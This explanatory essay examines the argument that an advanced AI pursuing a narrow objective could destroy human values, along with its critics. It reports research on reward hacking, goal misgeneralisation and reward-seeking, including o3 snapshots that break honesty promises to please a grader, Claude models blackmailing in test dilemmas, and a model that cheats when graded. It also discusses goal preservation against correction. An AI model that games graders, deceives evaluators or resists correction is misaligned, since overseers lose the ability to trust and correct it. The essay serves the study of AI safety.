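# Could an advanced AI with a narrow objective crowd out human values? The argument and its critics

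## The worst case, the best case and the steps of the argument

Writers on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have made two opposite forecasts. In the worst case, a very competent system pursuing a narrow task uses up or displaces whatever the task leaves out, including love, art and human beings. In the best case, equally competent machines end hunger and drudgery. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have argued about the worst case since the early 2000s, usually as part of the study of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or to most of what its future could hold.

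In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) described both a best and a worst case for superintelligence, which he defined as an intellect far ahead of the best human minds in nearly every field, from science to social skills. He thought such a machine could end disease and poverty and give people an indefinite lifespan, but that with the wrong goal it could turn the Earth into a paperclip factory. He reasoned that superintelligence would probably arrive sooner or later and could then protect humanity from other dangers, such as nanotechnology in war, so the overall risk seemed lowest if people built it with great care and as soon as possible.

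The worst case and the best case assume the same competence and differ only in the AI's goal. Competence here means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines intelligence in this sense as the power to maximise a given quantity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a leading proponent of the worst case, argued in *The Value Loading Problem* (2015) that competence is the reason to care about the subject at all, because more powerful minds have larger effects on the world and so more value is at stake in them. But competence alone favours neither forecast. Yudkowsky uses the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for inferring that a powerful intelligence will do something because it could, a mistake that believers in utopia can make as easily as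 believers in catastrophe.

### The terms of the argument

An *agent* is a system that takes in information about its situation and chooses actions to achieve an *objective*. Theorists often write an objective as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a numerical score, and picture the agent as choosing whatever action it expects to yield the highest score. The beauty of an outcome, or the number of people alive in it, then affects the agent's choice only if it changes the score. A *narrow objective* counts only some of the things people care about.

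When developers train a system by *reinforcement*, the system tries something, a person or a program gives the result a score, called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers choose the reward, but they do not directly choose the finished system's objective, which may differ from the reward.

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what someone really wants. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the familiar example of teachers who drill pupils for an examination at the expense of understanding. How poorly scores reflect understanding depends on *optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard and how ably a system pushes the world towards its target. Spending one lesson on past papers does little harm, but spending the whole year on them may do a good deal. *Misalignment* is the general term for an AI system's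 pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend.

### Smiles

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin proposed making superintelligent machines safe for people by giving them emotions rather than laws (Hibbard, 2001). Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would exploit the loopholes. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what those machines had learned into far more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard published a book on the idea in 2002.

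He saw some of the danger himself, warning that a machine that maximised average human happiness might learn to kill unhappy people. He advised against reducing its values to a single number. His model was a mother who loves each of her children and puts effort where a child needs it.

In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) objected that Hibbard's recogniser might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If it did, a superintelligence with that recogniser for its values might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which are much easier to make than happy people. Hibbard (2006), who had seen a draft, argued in *Reply to AIRisk* that it was contradictory to imagine a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a face, a distinction that even simple networks can learn.

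Yudkowsky answered in *Magical Categories*, a 2008 blog post, that noticing a difference is a separate task from drawing a category boundary. A superintelligence would see that a smiley and a face differ, but whether both count as a "smile" depends on the concept it formed in training, and the training examples do not settle that. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65536 possible images. A concept can include or exclude each image, which makes 2^(2^65536) possible concepts, and any realistic set of examples fits a vast number of them. If the positive examples are smiling people and the negative ones are frowns, cats and boats, "human smile" and "smile-shaped object" both fit every example.

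He illustrated the point with a story he admitted might not be true. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classified 100 new photographs correctly. In the Pentagon's own tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank pictures all came from cloudy days, so the network had learned to recognise clouds.

Yudkowsky then granted, for the sake of argument, that the machine acquires exactly Hibbard's own concept of a smiling human face. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can fix human faces into permanent smiles and manufacture copies of them. This version is harder to answer because the machine recognizes smiling faces correctly. Smiles are a proxy for happiness, and a more capable machine has easier ways to produce them than making people happy.

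The smile story still does not quite refute what Hibbard proposed. His machines would also have attended to voices, predictions of future happiness, and measures such as health and wealth. In comments to Yudkowsky, Hibbard also said that he had moved beyond hard-wired recognition. In his 2004 scheme, people's expressions of agreement would shape the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful machine would then mass-produce expressions of agreement. The smile story does not settle whether a designer can ever close the gap by adding more and better measures.

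### Paperclips

Bostrom introduced the paperclip machine to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives. A superintelligence could have the sole goal of serving humanity, or of making as many paperclips as possible. The paperclip maker would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom suggested that well-meaning programmers might create such a system through a big design mistake, and that it would then turn the Earth, followed by more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

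Bostrom thought an agent would resist changes to its goal for a simple reason: it judges its options by the goal it has now. If it wants X and expects that coming to want Y would make X less likely, it has a reason to keep wanting X. Bostrom offered this as good news, since a machine with a friendly goal would keep it, but a machine with the goal of making paperclips would keep that goal for the same reason. He also described a subtler failure, in which a superintelligence creates a world that people now judge desirable but that turns out to be a false utopia, with essential parts of human flourishing permanently lost.

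Yudkowsky mentioned a machine devoted to making endless paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, some months before Bostrom presented his paper, and he has since said that people misread the example. In Bostrom's version, programmers specify the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's intended lesson, according to LessWrong, was that people might aim for some other goal and the machine's internal processes might still produce one that looks arbitrary to them. Careful wording would guard against the error in Bostrom's version but not the one Yudkowsky had in mind.

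The goal does not have to be trivial either. A machine whose only goal was to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing everyone. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

### Five claims, and who denies them

A reader who finds these stories absurd may have trouble saying which part is wrong. Yudkowsky once gave the economist Bryan Caplan four claims and asked which he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs would not be automatically nice, and that a paperclip maximiser would want people's atoms and would seek control of resources. He rejected the conclusion and the claim that AI might gain in capability very rapidly. The five claims below are likewise meant to help readers identify which step they reject. What happens to the omitted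 goods and whether the loss is permanent are separate steps because critics attack each separately.

1. Advanced AI will have a narrow objective. Heylighen denies this of language models, which in his view absorb human values along with the human writing they learn from.
2. Strong pursuit of a narrow objective ruins the goods it leaves out. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, whom a reader of Caplan's post quotes, expects very intelligent machines to be as uninterested in people as people are in ants.
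3. The system will gather resources and resist correction. Heylighen denies this too, because language models lack the drive of living things to keep themselves going.
4. The system's capability will outrun people's power to correct it. Economists who expect gradual progress, such as Caplan and Robin Hanson, typically deny this.
5. The loss will be permanent. Engineers who expect to repair failures as they come, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, deny this.

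The conclusion that such a system could permanently destroy most of what people value depends on all five steps. If the objective includes everything people care about, a competent system produces the best case. If a system can pursue a narrow objective to the limit while love and art continue, little is lost; the formal results on omitted goods bear on this step. Owners can repair a system that accepts correction, and they can overpower one that resists if its abilities don't far exceed theirs. If the damage is reversible, people can survive a disaster and rebuild.

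An argument of this shape invites arithmetic. The probability that all five claims hold is a product:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

Setting every factor at 90% gives 59%, and setting every factor at 50% gives about 3%. One of Caplan's readers gave each of Yudkowsky's four claims a 50% chance and got about 6%. The bars in the formula mean "given that". A person may doubt in general that losses to AI would be permanent, but still have to accept that they almost certainly would be if a hostile system had already escaped correction. Multiplying five estimates made without these conditions understates the risk whenever the claims support one another in this way. The product also covers only this route to disaster, and leaves out deliberate misuse and any slower loss of human influence.

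Other writers divide the argument differently. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a version in four steps: people build agents, fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and make them highly competent, so that AIs come to control the future and steer it against people's long-run interests. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) uses two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each "survival story" is a way for one of the premises to fail. Two premises are easy to remember, but the second combines the narrow objective, the ruin of other goods, the resistance and the permanence, so two people can reject it for entirely different reasons.

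*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, 209 of them about existential risk. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts. On existential risk, they differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who considers permanent control of a superintelligence impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures, the subjects of claims 4 and 5. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow every breakthrough and knowledge to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, while Yampolskiy holds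 that existential risks allow no second chance. The guests of one podcast are not a representative sample of the field, and for 76% of the conclusions the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unstated. But confidence like LeCun's also appears in the popular "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument, one of three that *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs from blogs and opinion pieces.

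None of the five claims requires an AI to hate anyone or to be conscious. A chess program can take a queen without ill will. Yudkowsky told Caplan that the paperclip maximiser has no feelings against people, but their bodies contain atoms it could use, and it would make fewer paperclips if it left them alive. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would have any inner life.

Interviewers from the podcast Bankless asked Yudkowsky why a superintelligence would not simply leave the Earth and ignore the people on it. He replied, in the published *Transcript*, that it could if it wanted to, and that it would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. Without that care, it could start colonising the universe slightly earlier by consuming the Earth's accessible energy as it left. If he is right, human extinction requires an objective that gives people practically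 no weight, though one that gave them a little might let them survive while still taking away much of what makes their lives worth living.

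## Whether training gives an AI a narrow objective

The case for claim 1, that advanced AI will have a narrow objective, usually begins with the *orthogonality thesis*. This is Bostrom's name for the idea that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). Dung (2023) notes in *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks* that "intelligence" here again means only skill at reaching goals.

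The thesis is a reply to people who expect a clever enough machine to work out what is right and do it. Some philosophers reject it. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argued that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To outdo people at everything, a machine would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. In their view, though, the thesis is plausible only for skill at reaching fixed goals. One possible reply draws on Bostrom's argument about goal stability, because a machine that reflects on its goals would still judge them by the goals it has now.

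Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that someone could build a highly intelligent machine devoted to a narrow goal, such as making paperclips. It does not show that the training methods developers use are likely to produce one, so supporting Claim 1 also requires an estimate of that likelihood.

Yudkowsky's count of the concepts that would fit a set of smiling faces makes it seem very unlikely that training would find the intended one. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two machine-learning researchers, criticised this style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), because it would also prove that neural networks never work on new examples. There are 10^10,000 ways to label 10,000 new images of handwritten digits, and nearly all of them are nonsense, yet ordinary networks trained to read digits label more than 99% of such images correctly. Training heavily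 favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions is little evidence of which one it will find.

Their point shows that one argument for claim 1 is bad, but it doesn't refute the claim. The new digits resemble those in training, whereas the worry about advanced AI concerns situations unlike those in training. Whether claim 1 is true depends on which objectives training favours and how they carry over to such situations.

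### Two ways to get the objective wrong

Developers may reward the wrong thing. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent whose designers wanted it to water tomatoes and rewarded it for seeing few dry ones. It learned to put a bucket over its head, which kept it from seeing any dry tomatoes, and it stopped watering. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

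An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. Researchers rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so an agent that grabbed every key would have scored about as well as one that aimed only to open chests. When the researchers moved the trained agent to an environment with plenty of keys, it still found its way around and picked things up competently, but it collected keys and ignored the chests.

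This competence separates misalignment from ordinary failure. Dung points out that a chess program that loses to mediocre players is not misaligned, because its goal is to win and it just plays badly. Many researchers call choosing a good goal *outer alignment* and getting the system to adopt that goal *inner alignment*. The tomato agent is a failure of outer alignment, and better rewards would have helped. The key collector is a failure of inner alignment. It needed more varied training, including some levels with plentiful keys, where hoarding them would have lowered its score.

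Neither example involves much of a catastrophe, and a slightly wrong objective would not produce one. In Thorstad's example, a system that valued people's drinking green tea a little too much would count as misaligned. He argues that the worst case requires much more severe misalignment. The system might care far too little about people losing control of their future, or it might value something else so much that achieving it outweighs that loss, which he calls "rapid swamping".

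Even in a system that gives weight to human interests, another goal could swamp them. Suppose the system gains one point for each paperclip and loses a billion points if humanity loses control. If taking control would let it make a trillion extra paperclips, it comes out 999 billion points ahead. If it gained nothing after its first million paperclips, the extra paperclips could not make up for the loss. So it matters whether the gains level off as well as what the objective includes, and an objective can be narrow in effect even when it appears to give human interests a large weight.

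Thorstad grants that rewards will sometimes be wrong and that goals will sometimes misgeneralise, but he doubts that either error grows this large. Many of the standard examples involve very simple agents, and he thinks the range of likely errors narrows as systems become more capable and encounter more kinds of situations, much as it does in people.

### The common-sense objection

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system reads all the biomedical literature and identifies millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it gives every living person several tumours because that is the fastest way to test the compounds.

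Many readers find this incredible, because a machine able to read all of medicine and seize control of eight billion bodies would surely know that "cure cancer" does not mean "at any cost". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies analogy and abstraction, calls the opposite assumption the fallacy of "dumb superintelligence". She argues that understanding what people mean is a large part of intelligence, so a system that lacked it would also be too limited to take over the world. Hibbard made a similar complaint about the smiley faces in 2006, when he could not point to a machine that followed ordinary instructions.

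Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024 that he describes as far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, replying that its goal would be to end suffering and save lives and that the plan would cause needless harm. He also suggested collecting keys in a game without opening chests, and it replied that this would miss the point of the game.

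The result is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Russell's story. Developers no longer have to write a goal as a formula and hope it is complete. Language models learn a great deal about what people value, including exceptions that nobody thinks to state, from the text they learn to predict. In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope argued that models would learn human values early in training, before they could deceive anyone, because those values appear throughout the data. They added that developers can inspect every number in an artificial network and adjust all of them in whatever direction improves its behaviour, which nobody can do with a human brain.

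Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, based a different version of the objection on how organisations adopt technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that a system would have to prove itself in unimportant jobs before anyone put it in charge of important ones. A system that took instructions too literally would fail those early trials, so nobody would trust it with more important work.

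This is a good answer to the worry that a machine will take its instructions too literally, but a weaker answer to the worry that it will know what its testers want and do it only while being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI systems can deceive evaluators, but regard this as an engineering problem for developers to tackle during development and after deployment. Their confidence therefore depends on whether developers can detect deception, which is harder when the machine has common sense.

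### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Defenders of the worst case reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. Rob Bensinger made this argument in a 2013 LessWrong essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. A confidence trickster may understand his victim's hopes better than her family does, and use that understanding to rob her. Russell's machine could likewise know that the tumours would horrify people. That knowledge would affect its plans only if its objective gave weight to their horror, or if their horror might lead them to stop it.

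GPT-4o's answers can't show which objective training gave it. A model that cares about patients would refuse to give them tumours, but so would one that has learned which answers people approve of, or one that is good at predicting what a decent person would write. All three would give roughly the answers Thorstad received. He also described the plan to the model in a sentence, which makes it easy to condemn. The key-collecting agent, by contrast, had only its rewards to learn from, and nobody described its mistake to it.

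But the reply shows only that a system can understand human values without being motivated by them, which is the orthogonality thesis again. It doesn't show how often this happens in systems trained on human text. The trickster is memorable partly because most people who understand someone's hopes don't try to exploit them. A language model's statements and actions also come from the same network, so evidence about one is some evidence about the other.

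Better evidence would come from cases where the two explanations predict different behaviour. If a model cares about what its users want, it should keep serving them even when it expects a reward for doing something else, or sees no sign that anyone is scoring it. Training it to act well in one kind of situation should also improve its behaviour in quite different ones, since a value applies beyond the examples used to teach it.

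A problem with all such tests is that a capable model may recognise them as tests. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about what an evaluation is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is surprising, because one might expect a model to behave best when it knows that someone is watching. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so test scores help in comparing models even where they don't accurately predict how often a given model will misbehave.

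### Training a model to please its grader

Developers now train language models heavily on tasks such as coding, where an automated *grader* scores each attempt, often by running tests on the code. A model might learn from this to do the job well, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to score highly, a disposition called *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what developers want, nobody can tell the two dispositions apart by watching the model's behavior.

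*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell whether a model follows the preferences of its grader or those of users or OpenAI's leadership. The team, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (a company that tests AI systems for deception and related problems), trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did the same tasks. If each copy used the style that the grader preferred in its own documents, the model was siding with the grader.

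Several details of the experiment guard against simpler explanations. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behave, so the copies could not simply imitate a model they had read about. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a trap. They used two opposing parties because an earlier design with only one had failed. One model learned that EU law favoured a certain style, reasoned that OpenAI's leadership must favour it too, and adopted it for the leadership's sake.

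The measure of siding with the grader is

gap = logit R(grader likes f, other party dislikes f) − logit R(grader dislikes f, other party likes f)

Here f is a feature such as double quotation marks, R is the share of answers that contain it, and logit R is the natural logarithm of the odds, R/(1 − R). A positive gap means the model leans towards the grader. Logits are useful because a feature that already appears in 95% of answers can rise by only five percentage points, however strong the model's preference.

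To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single training run for capability, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more and more as the run went on. Its choices between other parties changed comparatively little, which suggests that training made it more sensitive to graders in particular, not just more easily influenced in general.

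Another test involved honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish its task only by breaking that promise.

| Stage of the o3 run | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
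| Late | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late model therefore broke its promises 87% of the time when it had learned that its developers wanted honesty, sometimes while acknowledging the conflict in its written reasoning. It had broken them at a similar rate before reading any invented documents. It kept its promises when it expected a reward for doing so.

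This demonstrates very directly that a model can understand what its developers want and do something else. The researchers acknowledge that the result has limits. These copies of o3 had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The tests covered coding and related agent tasks, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some kinds of situations and not others. The early model broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because so much discussion of honesty had made it more prominent.

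Training on other tasks can also strengthen the tendency. A version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to repeat the main finding on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published copies from before and after training on automatically graded tasks, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that every model trained on graded tasks becomes a reward-seeker.

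A grader's approval is an unusual narrow objective because the behaviour it produces depends on the grader. A model with this objective will behave well if the grader is wise and attentive, but will do whatever looks right if the grader is careless. If there is no grader, its developers have little basis for predicting what it will do. The usual remedy for a misgeneralised goal is to add training situations in which pursuing the wrong goal scores badly. That may not work here, because the grader assigns the scores and so pleasing the grader scores well in every training situation.

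### Why an unrewarded trait can spread

Nobody sets out to reward a model for thinking about graders. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a trait can spread anyway, using an equation that the geneticist George Price devised for evolution. If T is the average level of a trait in a model's answers, then one step of training changes it by

T(next) − T(now) = Cov(w, s)

where s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the answers that gain probability tend to be those that show the trait. The equation is exact provided that each answer's trait score stays fixed.

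Suppose that half of a model's answers involve guessing what the grader checks, and that these answers succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 40% of the time. Each training step keeps the successful answers and drops the rest. Overall success is 50%, so w is 2 for a success and 0 for a failure. The average of w × s is then 0.6, the covariance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the share of answers that involve guessing rises from 50% to 60%. If the two success rates stayed the same, the odds of guessing would grow by half at each step, and after ten steps about 98% of answers would involve it, even though no reward was given for guessing itself.

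Developers can tell little from the reward alone about how training is changing a model's traits. In one set of runs in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the settings differed only in how a trait related to good answers. Reward rose in the same way in every run even though the trait changed differently, so a developer who watched only the reward could not have told the runs apart.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research extended this kind of accounting in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026). Their method, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They checked it on several training set-ups and models. One uncomfortable prediction is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training should favour strategies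 that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

If a thousand training steps are divided evenly among ten kinds of task, a habit useful for only one kind gets about a hundred steps of reinforcement, while a habit useful for all ten gets a thousand. *Physics of RL*, a post describing a mathematical toy model, similarly finds that sufficiently diverse training can make reward-seeking thoughts dominant even when they are very rare at the outset. In the model, each tenfold drop in how common these thoughts are at the start multiplies the diversity needed by a roughly constant factor.

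This complicates Thorstad's suggestion that wider experience will shrink the errors. Varied training probably does stop a model from hoarding keys, but it may also favour a general aim that fits every training task and still differs from the one developers intended. A toy model cannot show how strong this effect will be in a real system, and real developers also train their models on human text and on good conduct, both of which favour other aims.

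### How far good training spreads

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues tested whether training an AI to behave well also improves its behaviour in situations the training did not cover. They gave older Claude models fictional dilemmas, in some of which an AI agent could resort to blackmail. Training on prompts very similar to the test cut the blackmail rate but did not improve the models' results on a separate automated audit of their behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

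Anthropic considers such training risky because it removes the behavior a test would detect but leaves most of the underlying problem. It got better results from training on material that looked nothing like the test, including documents about Claude's constitution (the company's account of how the model should behave and why), stories about AIs acting admirably, and conversations in which Claude advised a user facing a hard ethical choice.

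Giving reasons also helped. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a secondary report on the study, training on examples of good responses lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation added lowered it to 3%. The advice conversations, about 3 million tokens (short pieces of text), worked as well as 85 million tokens of data that imitated the test.

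This is some of the best evidence available to critics of the worst case. A model that learned only which answers score well on ethical advice would have no obvious reason to stop blackmailing people in a different kind of task. The improvement carried over, which suggests that training changed something more general than a list of approved responses. Training might still have taught the model what a well-behaved AI does in a test. The scores alone cannot rule this out, and none of these tests, unlike the o3 study, set the model's values against what it expected a grader to reward.

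In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the May study, which found that the effects of some kinds of training generalize but those of the most obvious kind do not.

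Values that do take hold may weaken with later training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave models arbitrary preferences, including one for cheese and one for America, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. After a control run on harmless prompts, the preference for cheese remained at 90% or more. The preference for America ended between 18.8% and 89.0%, although nothing in that run rewarded the opposite. After ordinary coding training, the preference for America was 59.5% in models that had learned assigned rules and 77.0% in models whose rules came with underlying values. Giving reasons again seems to have helped. The order of training also matters, because training a model for skill after instilling good values may weaken those values.

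Bad behaviour learned in training varies just as much in how far it spreads to other situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two studies with nearly opposite results. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it became broadly malicious, recommending violence to people who wanted money and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The resulting model, nicknamed Hacker Opus, cheated inventively on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It also refused to help with terrorism or to escape onto the internet.

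Hacker Opus's bad behaviour returned when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a grader in plain view. It then did things it otherwise refused to do. So the model seems to have had a narrow objective in one kind of situation and decent aims in others. That is much milder than what claim 1 describes, but the model's behaviour still depends heavily on which situation it takes itself to be in. An agent running a company's accounts, with monthly targets and a dashboard, might treat that work much like a graded task.

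### A wrong goal or no steady goal

All of this assumes that a badly behaved model is pursuing something. It may just be erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues took up this possibility in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), using a standard division of error into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10. One model answers 14 every time, so its bias is 4, its squared error is 16 and its incoherence is zero. Another answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Its average is right and its squared error is also 16, but all of that error comes from variance, so its incoherence is one. A system devoted to paperclips would resemble the model that always answers 14.

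The study tested reasoning models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Larger models were more coherent than small ones on easy tasks, but often no more coherent, and sometimes less, on the hardest tasks. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right direction sooner than they learned to follow it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

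If that holds for much stronger systems, it weakens claim 1, because the worst case needs a machine that keeps pursuing the same goal for a long time. But a system can give inconsistent answers and still have a consistent aim, just as a chess player who opens differently in every game is trying to win all of them. The late o3 model's behaviour also shifted in a consistent direction when its information about the grader changed, which would not have happened if the model were merely erratic.

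Developers also have a commercial reason to make their systems steadier, since customers want agents that perform consistently. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts at the same problem reduced the variation in the results. Combining attempts does not remove bias, however, so if the attempts share a mistaken aim, the combined system will pursue that aim more reliably.

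## What strong optimisation does to goods the objective leaves out

Suppose that training does produce a system with a steady, narrow aim. Claim 2 is that if the system pursues this aim strongly enough, it ruins the goods that the aim leaves out. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued for a strong form of this claim, that a future not shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He imagined a critic replying that a galaxy of creatures quite unlike people might find great value in goals of their own. Yudkowsky did not object to strange civilisations, but he doubted that a goal chosen without regard to human values would produce an interesting one.

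His best-known example is boredom. People tire of repeating even an excellent experience. A machine whose objective included everything people value except novelty might find the single best experience and replay it forever. By "fragile" he meant that losing any one of several ingredients of human values would remove nearly all the worth of the future. This is a stronger claim than that human values are complicated.

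### Four goods and a budget

Whether losing one good destroys all welfare depends on how goods combine to produce it. Suppose a society divides 100 units of resources equally among food, safety, love and art, and its welfare is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so that each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. Each good gets 25 units, and welfare is 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20.

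Now a machine takes over the budget and maximises only food and safety. It gives 50 units to each and nothing to love or art, and welfare falls to √50 + √50, or about 14.1. If the budget doubles, food and safety get 100 units each and welfare returns to 20. With more growth, people end up better off by this measure than they were at the start, although they have no love or art. An even split of the doubled budget would have given them 28.3. Whatever the size of the budget, the machine's split gives 29% less welfare than an even one.

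Many people would say that no amount of food makes up for a life without love. The geometric mean, here the fourth root of the product of the four amounts, represents their view. It starts at 25, falls to 0 when love or art reaches 0, and stays there however large the budget grows. Anyone who accepts this formula already agrees with Yudkowsky that value is fragile.

Reserving even a little for the missing goods changes the result a great deal. If the machine leaves one unit each for love and art and splits the other 98 equally between food and safety, the sum of square roots is 16 and the geometric mean is 7. The number of goods matters too. If welfare depended equally on 100 goods with one unit each, a machine that moved the whole budget into two of them would cut the sum of square roots from 100 to 14.1, and the budget would have to grow fifty-fold to bring the sum back to 100.

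The machine took resources away from love only because it could turn them into food and safety. If love depends on people's free evenings and the machine can't use those evenings, it won't crowd love out. The worst case therefore assumes a system that can use almost anything, including land, energy and the atoms in people's bodies. Crowding out depends on how much the goods rely on the same resources, whether more of one good can make up for less of another, and how fast the total supply of resources grows.

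### Goodhart's law

Before the machine took over, food and safety may have been a reasonable guide to welfare, since a society with plenty of both usually also had some love and art. They stopped being a guide when the machine began raising them at the expense of everything else. *Goodhart's law* is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of an academic department that maximises its number of publications. At first its research improves, but eventually its members publish many variations on the same paper.

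How quickly a proxy fails depends on the kind of errors it makes. Suppose that one plan in a thousand has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than any sound plan. A manager who picks the best-looking of ten plans has about a 1% chance of choosing a flawed one. With a thousand plans, the chance is 63%, and with ten thousand it is almost 100%. The chance rises only because the manager compares more plans, since the proxy is equally accurate in each case.

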